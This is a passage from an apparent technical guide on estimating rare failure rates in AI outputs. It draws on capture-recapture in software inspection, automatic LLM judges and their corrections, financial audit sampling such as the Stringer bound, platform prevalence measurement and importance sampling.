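With two inspectors, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate for a document with 29 defects would typically be about 16. Some other estimators had smaller median errors but occasionally gave totals several times too high. Briand and colleagues concluded that no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, they recommended the *jackknife*, which uses the number of defects that only one person found. In its simplest form, if $k$ reviewers find $D$ different failures and exactly one reviewer found $f_1$ of them, the estimate is

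$$\hat F = D + \frac{k-1}{k} f_1 .$$

In the example with 13 easy and 13 hard failures, four reviewers would find about 17 different failures, and the jackknife would give a total of about 20. That total is closer to the true 26 than the 16 from two reviewers, but it takes twice as many readings.

Briand and colleagues tried scaling up an estimate that usually comes out 45% too low, but this failed to correct it. For two inspectors, scaling roughly tripled the variance of the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. It also left the worst underestimates too low and pushed nearly correct estimates well above the true number. The same paper mentions a study by El-Emam and others in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, with a median error of zero. Such guesses may therefore be less biased than the formula, though Briand and colleagues warn that relying on them alone makes the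 decision to inspect again less transparent.

A poor estimate of the defect count can still be good enough for deciding whether to inspect again. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections by two people under 48 combinations of reviewer skill and defect difficulty. Chapman's variant of the two-reviewer formula led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again.

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that there was too little practical experience with it. *Sampling in software development* (Runeson, 2008) still described the theory as well established but industrial practice as underdeveloped.

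### When the reviewers find nothing in common

If the two lists don't overlap, the Lincoln-Petersen formula divides by zero. Chapman's variant avoids this by adding one to each count:

$$\hat F = \frac{(n_A+1)(n_B+1)}{m+1} - 1 .$$

If A finds 3 failures, B finds 2 and none match, this gives 11. But the data hardly support that number over any other. Even if there were only 5 failures, the lists would have no overlap one time in ten, and with 1,000 failures they would almost never overlap. The reviewers can conclude that they have probably missed many failures, but they can't say how many.

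A random sample from the company's whole log would constantly have this problem. If two people each read the same 2,000 outputs, those outputs contain about 2 failures. If each person finds a different one, Chapman's formula estimates 3 failures in total, and if both people miss both, it estimates zero. Capture-recapture is useful only where failures are common enough for both reviewers to find a reasonable number of the same ones, such as in agent tasks. It also requires at least two readings per item, so for the same number of readings, the company has to at least halve its sample to learn how good its reviewers are.

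### Flags from an automatic judge

An automatic judge can read the entire log. Suppose the company's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 failures, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 sound outputs, so only about 8% of the 10,890 flagged outputs are failures.

This judge would agree with a careful reviewer on 99.0% of the outputs, but a program that never flagged anything would agree on 99.9%, so agreement is a poor reason to trust a judge with rare failures. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) criticises the common practice of checking agreement on a convenient sample and then dropping the human labels altogether.

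The share of flags that are true varies greatly between strata, even if the judge's error rates are the same everywhere.

| Stratum | Flags | True flags | Share true | Missed failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General chat | 7,062 | 63 | 0.9% | 7 |
| Coding | 2,089 | 90 | 4% | 10 |
| Medical questions | 1,060 | 162 | 15% | 18 |
| Long agent tasks | 679 | 585 | 86% | 65 |
| Total | 10,890 | 900 | 8% | 100 |

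If people reviewed all 1,739 outputs that the judge flagged in agent tasks and medical questions, they would find 747 failures. The same number of randomly chosen agent tasks would contain about 113. The judge is therefore very useful for finding failures to repair, despite its many false alarms.

The judge's error rates probably vary with what it is evaluating. Kim cites a study by Kumar and others that measured how well language models and experts agreed when rating 21 aspects of empathic communication. Agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A judge that evaluates code well could still miss most wrong drug doses.

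Because automatic judges are cheap, a company might try capture-recapture with two of them instead of two people. If two such judges made independent errors, each would flag 10,890 outputs and they would agree on about 910. The formula would give an estimate of 130,000 failures in a log that contains 1,000. To remove the false flags first, people would have to read nearly 21,000 outputs. Even then, two language models trained on similar text may miss the same failures, which would make the estimate too low.

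### Correcting the judge's count

The company can try to remove the false flags arithmetically. The judge's flag rate $q$ follows the same equation as the human one, $q = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$. Solving for the failure rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

With a flag rate of 1.089%, this is $(0.01089-0.01)/(0.9-0.01) = 0.001$, which is exactly right. But the company has to measure $s$ and $f$, and a small error in $f$ ruins the answer. If people check the judge on 1,000 sound outputs, they will see about 10 false flags, give or take 3. The resulting standard error in the failure rate is

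$$\frac{1}{0.89}\sqrt{\frac{0.01\times 0.99}{1000}} \approx 0.0035,$$

or 0.35 percentage points, about 3.5 times the rate being estimated. With 7 false flags instead of 10, the estimate would be 0.44%. With 11 or more, which happens 42% of the time, it would be negative.

Choi and colleagues give an approximate formula for all the sources of error. In terms of failures, with $M$ outputs judged, $n_1$ known failures and $n_0$ known sound items, it is

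$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{V_q + \theta^2 V_s + (1-\theta)^2 V_f}{(s-f)^2},$$

where $V_q = q(1-q)/M$, $V_s = s(1-s)/n_1$ and $V_f = f(1-f)/n_0$ are the variances of the three measured rates.

Judging more outputs reduces only the first term in the numerator. The second term is tiny when failures are rare, because it contains $\theta^2$, so nearly all the remaining error comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate. To get a relative standard error of 10%, people would have to label about 1.25 million sound outputs. Without the judge, they would have to label about 100,000 randomly chosen outputs. The correction needs fewer human labels than random sampling only if the judge wrongly flags no more than about 8 in 10,000 sound outputs.

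Choi and colleagues compared the correction with random sampling on real models. Eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each of two benchmarks. The correction needed fewer human labels than random sampling for 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

The best result came from GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, where the correction needed about 31% fewer labels than random sampling. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, the correction needed four times as many labels as random sampling, even though the judge was right 84% of the time. A judge that approved every answer would have been right 81% of the time, because GPT-5.5 had answered 81% of the questions correctly. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 as a judge flagged about 60% of wrong answers but also 16% of right ones.

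These results make the judges look better than they would in practice. Choi and colleagues assumed that people could obtain the ideal mix of right and wrong answers for checking the judge, and left out the cost of finding them. They also assumed at first that running the judge was free. When they added its cost, the price of a human label above which the judge saved money ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 across the six successful combinations. Wrong answers were also far more common in these tests than failures are in the company's log, where finding 100 failures by random sampling would take about 100,000 reviews.

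### Combining the judge with a random human sample

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids measuring the judge's error rates separately. It starts with the judge's average over all items and adds the average difference between human and judge in a random sample. If the judge gives item $i$ a value $g_i$, and people label $n$ of the $N$ items, the estimate is

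$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} (y_i - g_i).$$

The second term cancels the judge's bias on average, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but never biases it.

The human labels must come from a random sample in which every item had a known, non-zero chance of selection. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) uses a version of the method that allows unequal chances and weights each human correction by one divided by the item's chance of selection. Reviewers can therefore read a larger share of the flagged outputs, but they must also read some of the others. If they read only flagged outputs, they could remove the false flags, but the 100 missed failures would be left out of the estimate. The labels must also be correct, or the method will reproduce the reviewers' errors.

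With the company's judge, the simplest version makes the estimate less precise, because false flags add more noise than true flags remove. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, a random sample of 2,000 outputs contains about 20 false flags and usually no missed failures. The standard error is 0.22 percentage points, three times the 0.071 the company would get by ignoring the judge.

Wang and Li found something similar in real data. They used three language models to classify text and estimated how much the categories differed between sources. In a hate-speech dataset, correcting the models' most likely labels gave larger errors than using the human labels alone, for all three models. Keeping the models' probabilities instead of only the top label reduced the error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3% to 21%. When they also used the human labels to learn how much to rely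 on each model's probabilities, the estimates were more accurate than those from human labels alone in all nine.

The company can do the equivalent by counting each flag as an 8% chance of failure instead of a certain failure. The standard error then falls to 0.068 points, slightly lower than without the judge. The gain is small because the judge's flags predict the human labels poorly.

Kim's sample-size formula shows how large the gain can be. Let $n^*$ be the number of human reviews needed without a judge, $N$ the number of items the judge rates, and $R^2$ the squared correlation between the human ratings and the values predicted from the judge. The number of human reviews needed for the same precision is

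$$n = \frac{1-R^2}{1/n^* - R^2/N}.$$

In one of Kim's examples, a study needs 200 human reviews without the judge, and $R^2$ is 0.7. If the judge rates 2,000 items, 65 human reviews are enough. Having the judge rate more items cannot reduce that number below $n^*(1-R^2)$, which is 60 here.

For a rare failure, $R^2$ is roughly the judge's sensitivity times the share of its flags that are correct. The table shows how much the false-positive rate affects $R^2$ when the failure rate is 0.1% and sensitivity is 90%.

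| False-positive rate | Share of flags that are true | $R^2$ | Fewest human reviews that can match 2,000 random ones |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 8% | 0.07 | 1,853 |
| 0.1% | 47% | 0.43 | 1,148 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 0.81 | 380 |

Kim's formula requires an estimate of $R^2$ from a pilot. If that estimate is too high, the main study will have too few human reviews. A random pilot of 400 from the company's log would usually contain no failures, so it couldn't measure $R^2$.

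Kim also recommends more human review where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. In her calculations, this reduced the number of reviews needed by up to 13%. The company would gain more by treating flagged and unflagged outputs as separate strata and drawing a random sample from each. With Neyman allocation, people would read about 460 flagged outputs and 1,540 unflagged ones, and the standard error would fall to about 0.029 points. But 86% of such samples would contain no missed failures, and the usual interval would then be calculated as if the unflagged outputs had no failures.

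### Sampling what the judge did not flag

Lawyers face a similar problem when they must hand over relevant documents in a lawsuit. Software selects the documents that look relevant, people check those, and the rest, often the great majority, go unread. To estimate how much the software missed, the lawyers draw a random sample from the unread documents and count the relevant ones. They call this an *elusion test*, and the elusion rate is the share of unread documents that are relevant.

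In the company's log, the judge leaves 989,110 outputs unflagged, and 100 of them are failures, an elusion rate of 0.01%. If people read a random sample of 2,000 unflagged outputs, they have an 82% chance of finding no failures. By the rule of three, the elusion rate could then still be as high as 0.15%, or nearly 1,500 missed failures. Since the judge caught 900, its sensitivity could be as low as 38%.

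A low elusion rate is easy to achieve when failures are rare. If a judge caught only half the failures, a sample of 2,000 unflagged outputs would still contain no failures about 36% of the time. If it caught none, this would happen 14% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its judge catches at least 80% of the failures, the company would need to review about 13,000 unflagged outputs and find no failures. Even its real judge, which catches 90%, would pass that test only about one time in four.

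The test is much more informative in a stratum where failures are common. The judge leaves about 9,300 agent tasks unflagged, and 65 of them (0.7%) are failures. If the company reviews 430 of the unflagged tasks, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. A few such cases may also show what the judge misses, such as a tool whose error messages it doesn't recognise.

An elusion test still relies on people to recognise failures the judge missed, and these are probably harder to spot than average. If reviewers caught only 57% of them and found none in a sample of 2,000 unflagged outputs from the whole log, there could still be up to about 2,600 missed failures instead of 1,500.

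## How auditors look for rare errors, and how software inspection differs

Financial auditors also have to judge records they have mostly not read. A company may record hundreds of thousands of transactions in a year, nearly all of them correctly, and its auditor checks a small share before giving an opinion on the accounts. Auditors usually want to know whether errors exceed a limit they set in advance, which is a narrower question than how common errors are.

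### Discovery sampling

In *discovery sampling*, the auditor first sets a *tolerable rate*, the highest error rate she is willing to accept. She then draws a sample large enough to have a 95% chance of containing at least one error if the true rate is at that limit. For a tolerable rate $t$, she needs the smallest $n$ for which

$$(1-t)^n \le 0.05 .$$

For a tolerable rate of 5%, the auditor needs a sample of 59 items. The auditor plans the sample with the same formula that gives the $3/n$ bound.

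*AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, has nearly the same example. It concerns tests of a company's controls, such as whether a manager approved each payment. If the tolerable rate is 5% and a sample of 60 contains no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. The auditor may not conclude this if the sample contains two or more deviations, even though two in 60 is only 3.3%. At a true rate of 5%, 42% of such samples would contain two deviations or fewer.

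An auditor who finds an error looks for its cause and often expands the review, which can weaken the original guarantee. Suppose she accepts the records if 59 items are clean. If she finds one error, she extends the sample to 93 items and accepts the records if she finds no more. Either rule would be sound by itself, because 59 items with no errors and 93 items with one error both put the upper bound on the error rate at 5%. But using both gives bad records two chances to pass, so records with a true error rate of 5% would pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. A further extension to 124 items, with two errors allowed, would raise this to about 9%.

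The company could use discovery sampling, with a tolerable rate of 5%, on its long agent tasks. Because 6.5% of these tasks are failures, 60 reviews would have a 98% chance of finding one. Sixty reviews of medical answers would have only an 11% chance. Auditors can use such small samples because they tolerate errors in 5% of items, 50 times the failure rate in the company's log.

### Sampling by the dollar

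An error rate counts a $10 mistake and a $10 million mistake equally. *Monetary-unit sampling*, also called dollar-unit sampling, gives every dollar in an account the same chance of selection, so auditors are more likely to check larger items. Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells developed an early version with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University and presented it in 1963. A US National Research Council panel recounts this history in its 1988 review, *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*.

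Suppose an account lists unpaid invoices worth $1,000,000, and the auditor can tolerate an overstatement of $50,000, or 5%. With 60 draws, she proceeds as follows:

1. List the invoices with a running total, so that every dollar has a number from 1 to 1,000,000.
2. Divide the total by 60 to get an interval of $16,667.
3. Pick a random dollar in the first interval, then take every 16,667th dollar after it.
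4. Check the whole invoice that contains each chosen dollar.

A $10,000 invoice has a 60% chance of selection and a $100 invoice has a 0.6% chance. Any invoice larger than the interval is certain to be selected, so auditors examine those separately. If all 60 draws show no errors, the 95% upper bound on the overstatement is 4.87% of the account, or $48,700, which is just within the limit.

Sampling dollars can also find errors more often than sampling invoices. The National Research Council panel cites a study of 55 sets of accounts receivable in which the median error rate was 2.4% of items but 4.0% of dollars, because larger items were more likely to contain errors. The researchers had chosen accounts with many errors, so typical rates are probably lower.

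The method is poor at finding value that is missing from the records. An invoice wrongly recorded at zero can't be selected, and one recorded at a tenth of its true value has a tenth of the chance it should have. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, for example, she could start from shipping documents.

### Taints and the Stringer bound

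Many errors affect only part of an item's value. The *taint* is the share of the recorded value that is wrong:

$$t_i = \frac{\text{recorded value} - \text{correct value}}{\text{recorded value}} .$$

An invoice recorded at $2,000 that should be $1,500 has a taint of 0.25. If the customer has paid in full but nobody recorded the payment, the taint is 1.

The *Stringer bound* uses taints to calculate an upper bound on the total overstatement. Let $Y$ be the recorded total, and let $p_U(j)$ be the upper bound on the error rate after $j$ errors in $n$ draws. If the auditor finds $m$ errors and sorts their taints from largest to smallest, the bound is

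$$Y\left\{p_U(0) + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl[p_U(j)-p_U(j-1)\bigr]\,t_j\right\}.$$

The first term covers errors that the sample could have missed and counts each as a complete error, with a taint of 1. Each error found raises the bound in proportion to its taint. The table gives the bound for the $1,000,000 account.

| Result of the sample | 60 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---:|---:|
| No errors | $48,700 | $29,500 |
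| One error with a taint of 0.25 | $55,700 | $33,800 |
| One error with a taint of 1 | $76,600 | $46,600 |

With 60 draws, a single invoice overstated by a quarter raises the bound above the $50,000 limit. With 100 draws, the account can still pass if the sample includes one completely false invoice. An auditor who expects to find an error or two should therefore start with a larger sample.

When the panel reported in 1988, nobody had proved that the Stringer bound always achieves its stated confidence. Simulations strongly suggested that it does, but that it is often much too high, so an auditor may conclude that a sound account is seriously wrong. Other methods give smaller upper bounds. With 100 draws and one taint of 0.25, a method based on the multinomial distribution gives 2.99% of the account, compared with 3.38% for Stringer. After 100 clean draws, a Bayesian method by Cox and Snell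 gives 1.18%, compared with 2.95% for Stringer, using a prior in which about 10% of the dollars are in items with errors and the average taint is 40%. As with failure rates, much of the reduction after a clean sample comes from the prior.

### Why ordinary intervals fail

Auditors needed special bounds because the usual methods performed very badly on accounts with few errors. In 1975, Neter and Loebbecke built test populations from real audit data and drew 600 samples of 100 items from each. The panel's review gives how often nominal 95.4% confidence intervals contained the true value.

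One method they tested was the *difference estimator*, which multiplies the average error per sampled item by the number of items in the account. Its intervals contained the true value only 21–31% of the time, depending on the population, when 0.5% of items had errors, and 30–42% of the time when 1% did. At the 0.5% rate, 61% of samples contain no errors, so their intervals have zero width.

Auditors could instead average the correct values in the sample and scale up to the whole account, ignoring the recorded values. The intervals from this method contained the true value 82–94% of the time, but the estimates were typically off by 18–36% of the account's total, which makes them too imprecise to detect a 5% misstatement. Stringer also objected that two samples without errors give different estimates because their invoices differ in size, although an auditor would want to draw the same conclusion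 from both.

Sampling by the dollar alone did not solve the problem. When Neter and Loebbecke combined it with an ordinary confidence interval, the interval contained the true value in 17.5% of samples from one population at an error rate of 0.5%. The Stringer bound performs better because it doesn't estimate the spread of the errors from a sample that may contain none.

The panel credits Kaplan with first recognising, in 1973, why these intervals might fail. An ordinary interval assumes that the estimate's distance from the truth, divided by its estimated standard error, follows a bell-shaped distribution. That may not hold when a great many items in an account have no error and a few have large ones. A sample that misses the large errors makes both the estimate and its standard error too small, so the interval is too narrow.

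Larger samples correct this slowly. In results that the panel reprints, Frost and Tamura simulated overstatements in 1% of items and calculated 95% intervals. The true error should exceed the upper limit of such an interval 2.5% of the time, but it did so 48.5% of the time with samples of 100 and 14.4% of the time with samples of 800. It was hardly ever below the lower limit. An ordinary interval for rare errors therefore tends to make the records look better than they are, and the same applies to AI failures that differ in size.

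Election auditors face the same pattern when they recount batches of ballots. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that errors in both elections and accounts are usually zero or small but can be large. Election auditors can sample batches in proportion to the largest error each could contain, much as financial auditors sample invoices in proportion to their value.

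### What the current audit standard requires

The PCAOB's standard doesn't require statistical sampling. Auditors may use judgement to choose the sample size and may select items haphazardly, as long as every item has some opportunity of selection. *Audit Sampling* (2017), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), describes a representative sample as one free from selection bias. Only a statistical sample has a stated confidence level, though, so a haphazard sample of AI outputs could not support an upper bound on the failure rate.

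The standard requires the auditor to consider the size of errors. She sets a *tolerable misstatement*, the largest total error she could accept in the account. She should examine individually any items too important to leave to chance, which may include items whose misstatement could reach the tolerable amount on its own. She samples from the rest and scales up the errors she finds, so $3,000 of overstatement in a sample of 50 items out of 1,000 gives a projected $60,000. She then adds the errors from the items she examined individually and compares the total with the tolerable misstatement, allowing for sampling error.

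Auditors can also use smaller samples if they have other evidence. An appendix to the standard multiplies four risks together: that an account is prone to serious misstatement, that the company's controls fail to catch it, that the auditor's other checks miss it, and that the sample misses it too. Suppose the auditor wants an overall risk of 5% and puts the first three at 100%, 50% and 30%. The sample may then have a risk of

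$$\frac{0.05}{1 \times 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 33\% .$$

For a tolerable error of 5%, this reduces the clean sample needed from 59 items to 22. The reduction depends on the risks being independent and on two judgements, 50% and 30%, that the sample doesn't test.

The control risk in the formula is the chance that a control lets through a serious total of failures. An AI company's automatic judge that misses 10% of failures could let through a serious total every time, so it would be a mistake for the company to use 10% as the control risk. People may also overlook the same failures as the judge, in which case the risks are not independent.

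### Using a model to choose what to audit

Auditors can use a model's predictions to choose which transactions to check without treating the predictions as evidence. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that can keep its stated confidence even if the predictions are poor. The method aims to produce an interval that contains the misstated share of the account's value with, say, 95% probability and is narrow enough for the auditor's purpose.

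The interval comes from a series of imaginary bets. Let $\pi(i)$ be transaction $i$'s share of the total recorded value, $f(i)$ the share of the transaction that is wrong, and $m$ a candidate for the account's overall misstated share. Each candidate starts with a wealth of 1. If the auditor draws transaction $I_t$ with probability $q_t(I_t)$, the wealth changes to

$$W_t(m) = W_{t-1}(m)\Bigl[1+\lambda_t(m)\bigl(Z_t-\mu_t(m)\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad Z_t = \frac{\pi(I_t)\,f(I_t)}{q_t(I_t)} .$$

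Here $\mu_t(m)$ is the misstatement that would remain among the unread transactions if $m$ were correct, and $\lambda_t(m)$ is the size of the bet, which the auditor fixes before the draw. If $m$ is the true share, the bet is fair, and $m$'s wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor therefore rules out every candidate whose wealth reaches 20, and the remaining candidates form the 95% interval.

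The word "ever" means the guarantee holds after every transaction, so the auditor can check the interval as often as she likes and stop when it is narrow enough. This avoids the problem with extending a discovery sample.

The ideal method would draw transactions in proportion to the amount of money misstated in each, but the auditor doesn't know those amounts. Shekhar and colleagues offer substitutes. Without a model, the auditor draws in proportion to recorded value, as in monetary-unit sampling. If she knows the model's scores are accurate to within a given percentage, she can draw in proportion to value times score. If she doesn't know how accurate they are, she draws by value and uses the scores only to adjust the findings. Each adjustment averages zero, so it can't bias the result, and its weight shrinks if earlier draws show the scores are uninformative.

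In simulations, drawing by value gave narrower intervals than drawing at random, and scores within 10% of the truth narrowed them further. But every simulated transaction was misstated, some by 40–50% of their value and the others by 0.1–1%, so the simulations don't show how much the method helps when most items are entirely correct. Scores within 10% of the truth are also much harder to achieve in that case, because an item with a true value of zero must be scored exactly zero. The model would already have to recognise every correct item.

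### Sampling what people see

Online platforms have adapted sampling by size to measure content that breaks their rules. They estimate *prevalence*, the share of all views that were of violating content. Facebook (2019) explained that a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one view, and compared this to testing air for pollutants. Facebook (2021) preferred prevalence to its proactive detection rate, then over 97%, because that rate doesn't show how much violating content the company missed.

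Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has people label samples of views. For some violations, it samples more heavily where they are more likely, which might be in groups rather than the main feed. Meta gives 0.18–0.20% as an example of a prevalence estimate. A simple random sample would need about 730,000 views to give a 95% interval that narrow. For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit. Finding no violations in about 7,500 random views would give a limit of 0.04%, Meta's example for terrorist propaganda.

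Labelling can change these figures more than sampling error does. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), it had given a similar explanation for violent and graphic content on Facebook. Meta sometimes has two people label the same view, with a third to settle disagreements, but this can't correct a mistake both reviewers make.

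On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The company credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. However, it had said in March that its next reports would also use AI tools in measuring prevalence, so some of the drop could come from the new way of labelling.

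Pinterest goes further and samples by both views and predicted risk. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for more than a year. An image or video with $C_j$ views and a risk score of $s_j$ gets the sampling weight

$$w_j = C_j\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon).$$

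The exponent $\gamma$ controls how strongly the score influences the draw, and the small constant $\epsilon$ gives items with very low scores a chance of selection. The estimate divides each finding by its probability of selection, so inaccurate scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Across three policy areas, samples drawn using the scores had 6 to 11 times the share of violations found in samples drawn by views alone.

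Pinterest uses a pilot to choose the exponent $\gamma$. The team samples with and without the scores for a few days and compares the number of violations found and the width of the intervals. In a simulation with 10,000 draws, increasing $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. At $\gamma = 4$, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma = 1$, because a few items with low scores got very large weights. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest exponent that finds enough violations.

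Pinterest has a language model label its samples, which contain 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for the policy areas described. False flags are again the main danger. People check a random subsample, and Pinterest corrects the estimate when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. For a violation found in 0.1% of items, that threshold is one false flag in 10,000 items. To show that the model's false-positive rate is below the threshold, people would need to check about 30,000 non-violating items without finding a false flag.

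### Sampling AI outputs by exposure

An ordinary chatbot reply has one reader, so sampling by views would hardly differ from sampling replies at random. Exposure matters when some outputs reach many more people than others, for example when a company publishes an AI-written help page or developers copy generated code into a popular program.

Suppose the company saved 100 of the replies in its log as standard answers and showed each to 10,000 users, while every other output had one reader. The 100 saved answers are 0.01% of the outputs but account for half of the 2 million views. If one of them is a failure, 0.55% of views show a failure, although the failure rate among outputs is still 0.1%. A random sample of 2,000 outputs has a 0.2% chance of including that answer.

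With 2,000 draws, the sampling interval is 1,000 views, and each saved answer has 10,000 views. By the auditors' rule for large items, people should read all 100 saved answers, which would use 5% of the budget. The other 1,900 reviews can go to the rest of the log, where every output has one view, so sampling by views gives each output the same chance of selection.

An agent's tasks can have a natural measure of size too. If the agent pays invoices, the reviewer can sample its tasks in proportion to the money each one moved. If it edits customer records, she can sample by the number of records each task changed, and a task that corrupted 3 of 12 records has a taint of 0.25. The Stringer bound would then give an upper limit on the share of records corrupted. As in auditing, tasks of size zero need a separate sample. If an agent should have paid an invoice but didn't, the task moved no money,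 so sampling by money would never select it.

The comparison with auditing fails when harm can exceed the recorded size. A $2,000 invoice can't be overstated by more than $2,000, so the Stringer bound can treat a taint of 1 as the worst case. But a $10 payment by an agent could reveal a customer's bank details and do far more than $10 of harm. A bound based on money or views is therefore valid only for those quantities, not for harm in general.

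### Auditing and software inspection compared

As Runeson explains, software teams apply sampling inspection during development instead of production because copying a program is trivial. They read specifications and code to remove faults before release. An auditor, by contrast, gives an opinion on records that somebody else has finished.

| | Financial auditing | Software inspection |
|---|---|---|
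| Aim | Decide whether total error is within a limit | Find faults so that developers can repair them |
| Item | A transaction or a unit of money | A document, or a section of text or code |
| Role of the pilot | Usually none, as earlier audits and risk assessments guide the sample size | Ranks documents for full reading |
| Reviewer error | Auditors try to make it negligible through planning and supervision | Teams can estimate it from the overlap between reviewers |
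| What no findings permit | An upper bound, which may be low enough to accept the account | A low place in the ranking, with no guarantee |
| When review stops | When the evidence shows that error is probably within the limit | When time runs out or few faults seem to remain |

A developer can copy a language model perfectly, like any program, but the model's outputs are new each time and can fail in new ways. The developer therefore needs to find causes it can repair, as software inspectors do, and to measure the outputs users receive, as auditors do.

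The auditors' treatment of a clean sample is much better for supporting a claim about the failure rate. Sample-driven inspection ranks a document with no faults in the pilot last, and people may never read the rest of it. That makes sense for finding faults quickly. But if the company did this, it would ignore general chat after 100 clean reviews, even though the failure rate there could still be as high as 3%. An auditor would report that bound and compare it with a limit she had already set.

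The auditors' treatment of reviewer error is less suitable. The current PCAOB standard states that good planning and supervision can reduce this error to a negligible level, though an amended version of that paragraph takes effect on December 15, 2026. That may be reasonable when a reviewer can compare an invoice with a shipping document. Reviewers of AI outputs often have nothing comparable to check against, and their task is closer to software inspection, where the average reviewer missed many faults. The company should therefore have two people read some of the same items where failures are common enough to measure how many both reviewers find.

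The company can also use the two approaches in turn. Suppose it starts with 60 agent tasks and a tolerable rate of 5%. It will find about four failures on average, so the tasks will almost certainly not pass. Inspection is then more useful than further sampling to measure the rate. People read other agent tasks that look similar and try to find the cause. After engineers make a repair, the company draws a fresh random sample from the new outputs and applies the auditors' test. It can't reuse the inspected tasks, because they came from the old version and people chose them for looking suspicious.

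The fresh sample should be larger than 60. If the repair reduced the failure rate to 1%, a sample of 60 would contain no failures only 55% of the time, so the company would often reject a successful repair. It could instead review 181 tasks and allow up to four failures. The repaired agent would then pass 96% of the time, while an agent with a 5% failure rate would still have only about a 5% chance of passing, as with the sample of 60.

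## Making rare output failures common enough to count

A developer can change how a model produces outputs so that failures occur more often, then adjust the count to estimate the original failure rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this approach to estimate failure rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 outputs. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no failures 95% of the time.

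### How importance sampling works

The method is called *importance sampling*. Suppose a model writes the output $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and a tester draws outputs from an altered version that writes it with probability $q(x)$. If the altered version writes a certain bad answer 500 times as often as the original, each copy in the sample should count for one five-hundredth. The tester therefore gives each output the weight $p(x)/q(x)$ and estimates the failure rate from $n$ outputs as

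$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a sound output. The estimate is right on average, provided the altered version has some chance of writing every failure that the original can write.

Suppose the company's assistant gets one medical question wrong in 0.1% of its answers, misplacing a decimal point in 0.08% and confusing two drugs in 0.02%. The table shows two altered versions of the assistant that each make errors in about half of their answers.

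| | Original | Balanced version | Weight | Lopsided version | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misplaced decimal point | 0.08% | 40% | 0.002 | 50% | 0.0016 |
| Confused drugs | 0.02% | 10% | 0.002 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

In 100 answers from the balanced version, the tester finds about 50 errors, each with a weight of 0.002. The estimated error rate is $50 \times 0.002/100$, or 0.1%, with a relative standard error of 10%. Ordinary sampling would need 99,900 answers for the same precision.

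The lopsided version makes just as many errors, but 90% of samples of 100 contain no drug confusions. The estimate is then about 0.08%, and the usual 95% interval runs from 0.064% to 0.096%, which excludes the true rate of 0.1%. In most of the other samples, a single confusion adds 0.2 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 0.28%, and that one answer accounts for 71% of it. The estimates still average 0.1% across samples, but hardly any are close to it.

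Testers often check for this problem with an effective sample size, here calculated from the weights of the failures:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The check's value is about 2 with 50 decimal errors and one confusion, a clear sign that the estimate depends on one answer. With 50 decimal errors and no confusion, the value is 50, so the check gives no warning in the more common case, when the estimate is too low.

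Long outputs make the weights more uneven. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an output's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Yang, Mittal and colleagues warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that even modest differences at each token can accumulate. For example, a ratio of 1.01 at each of 500 tokens gives a weight of about 145. The company's long agent tasks would therefore be among the hardest outputs to reweight.

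### Choosing what to make more common

The ideal altered version would produce only failures, in the same relative proportions as the original. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single output would be enough to find the rate exactly. Building this version requires already knowing what the failures are and how often each occurs, so testers have to guess, often from a labelled pilot.

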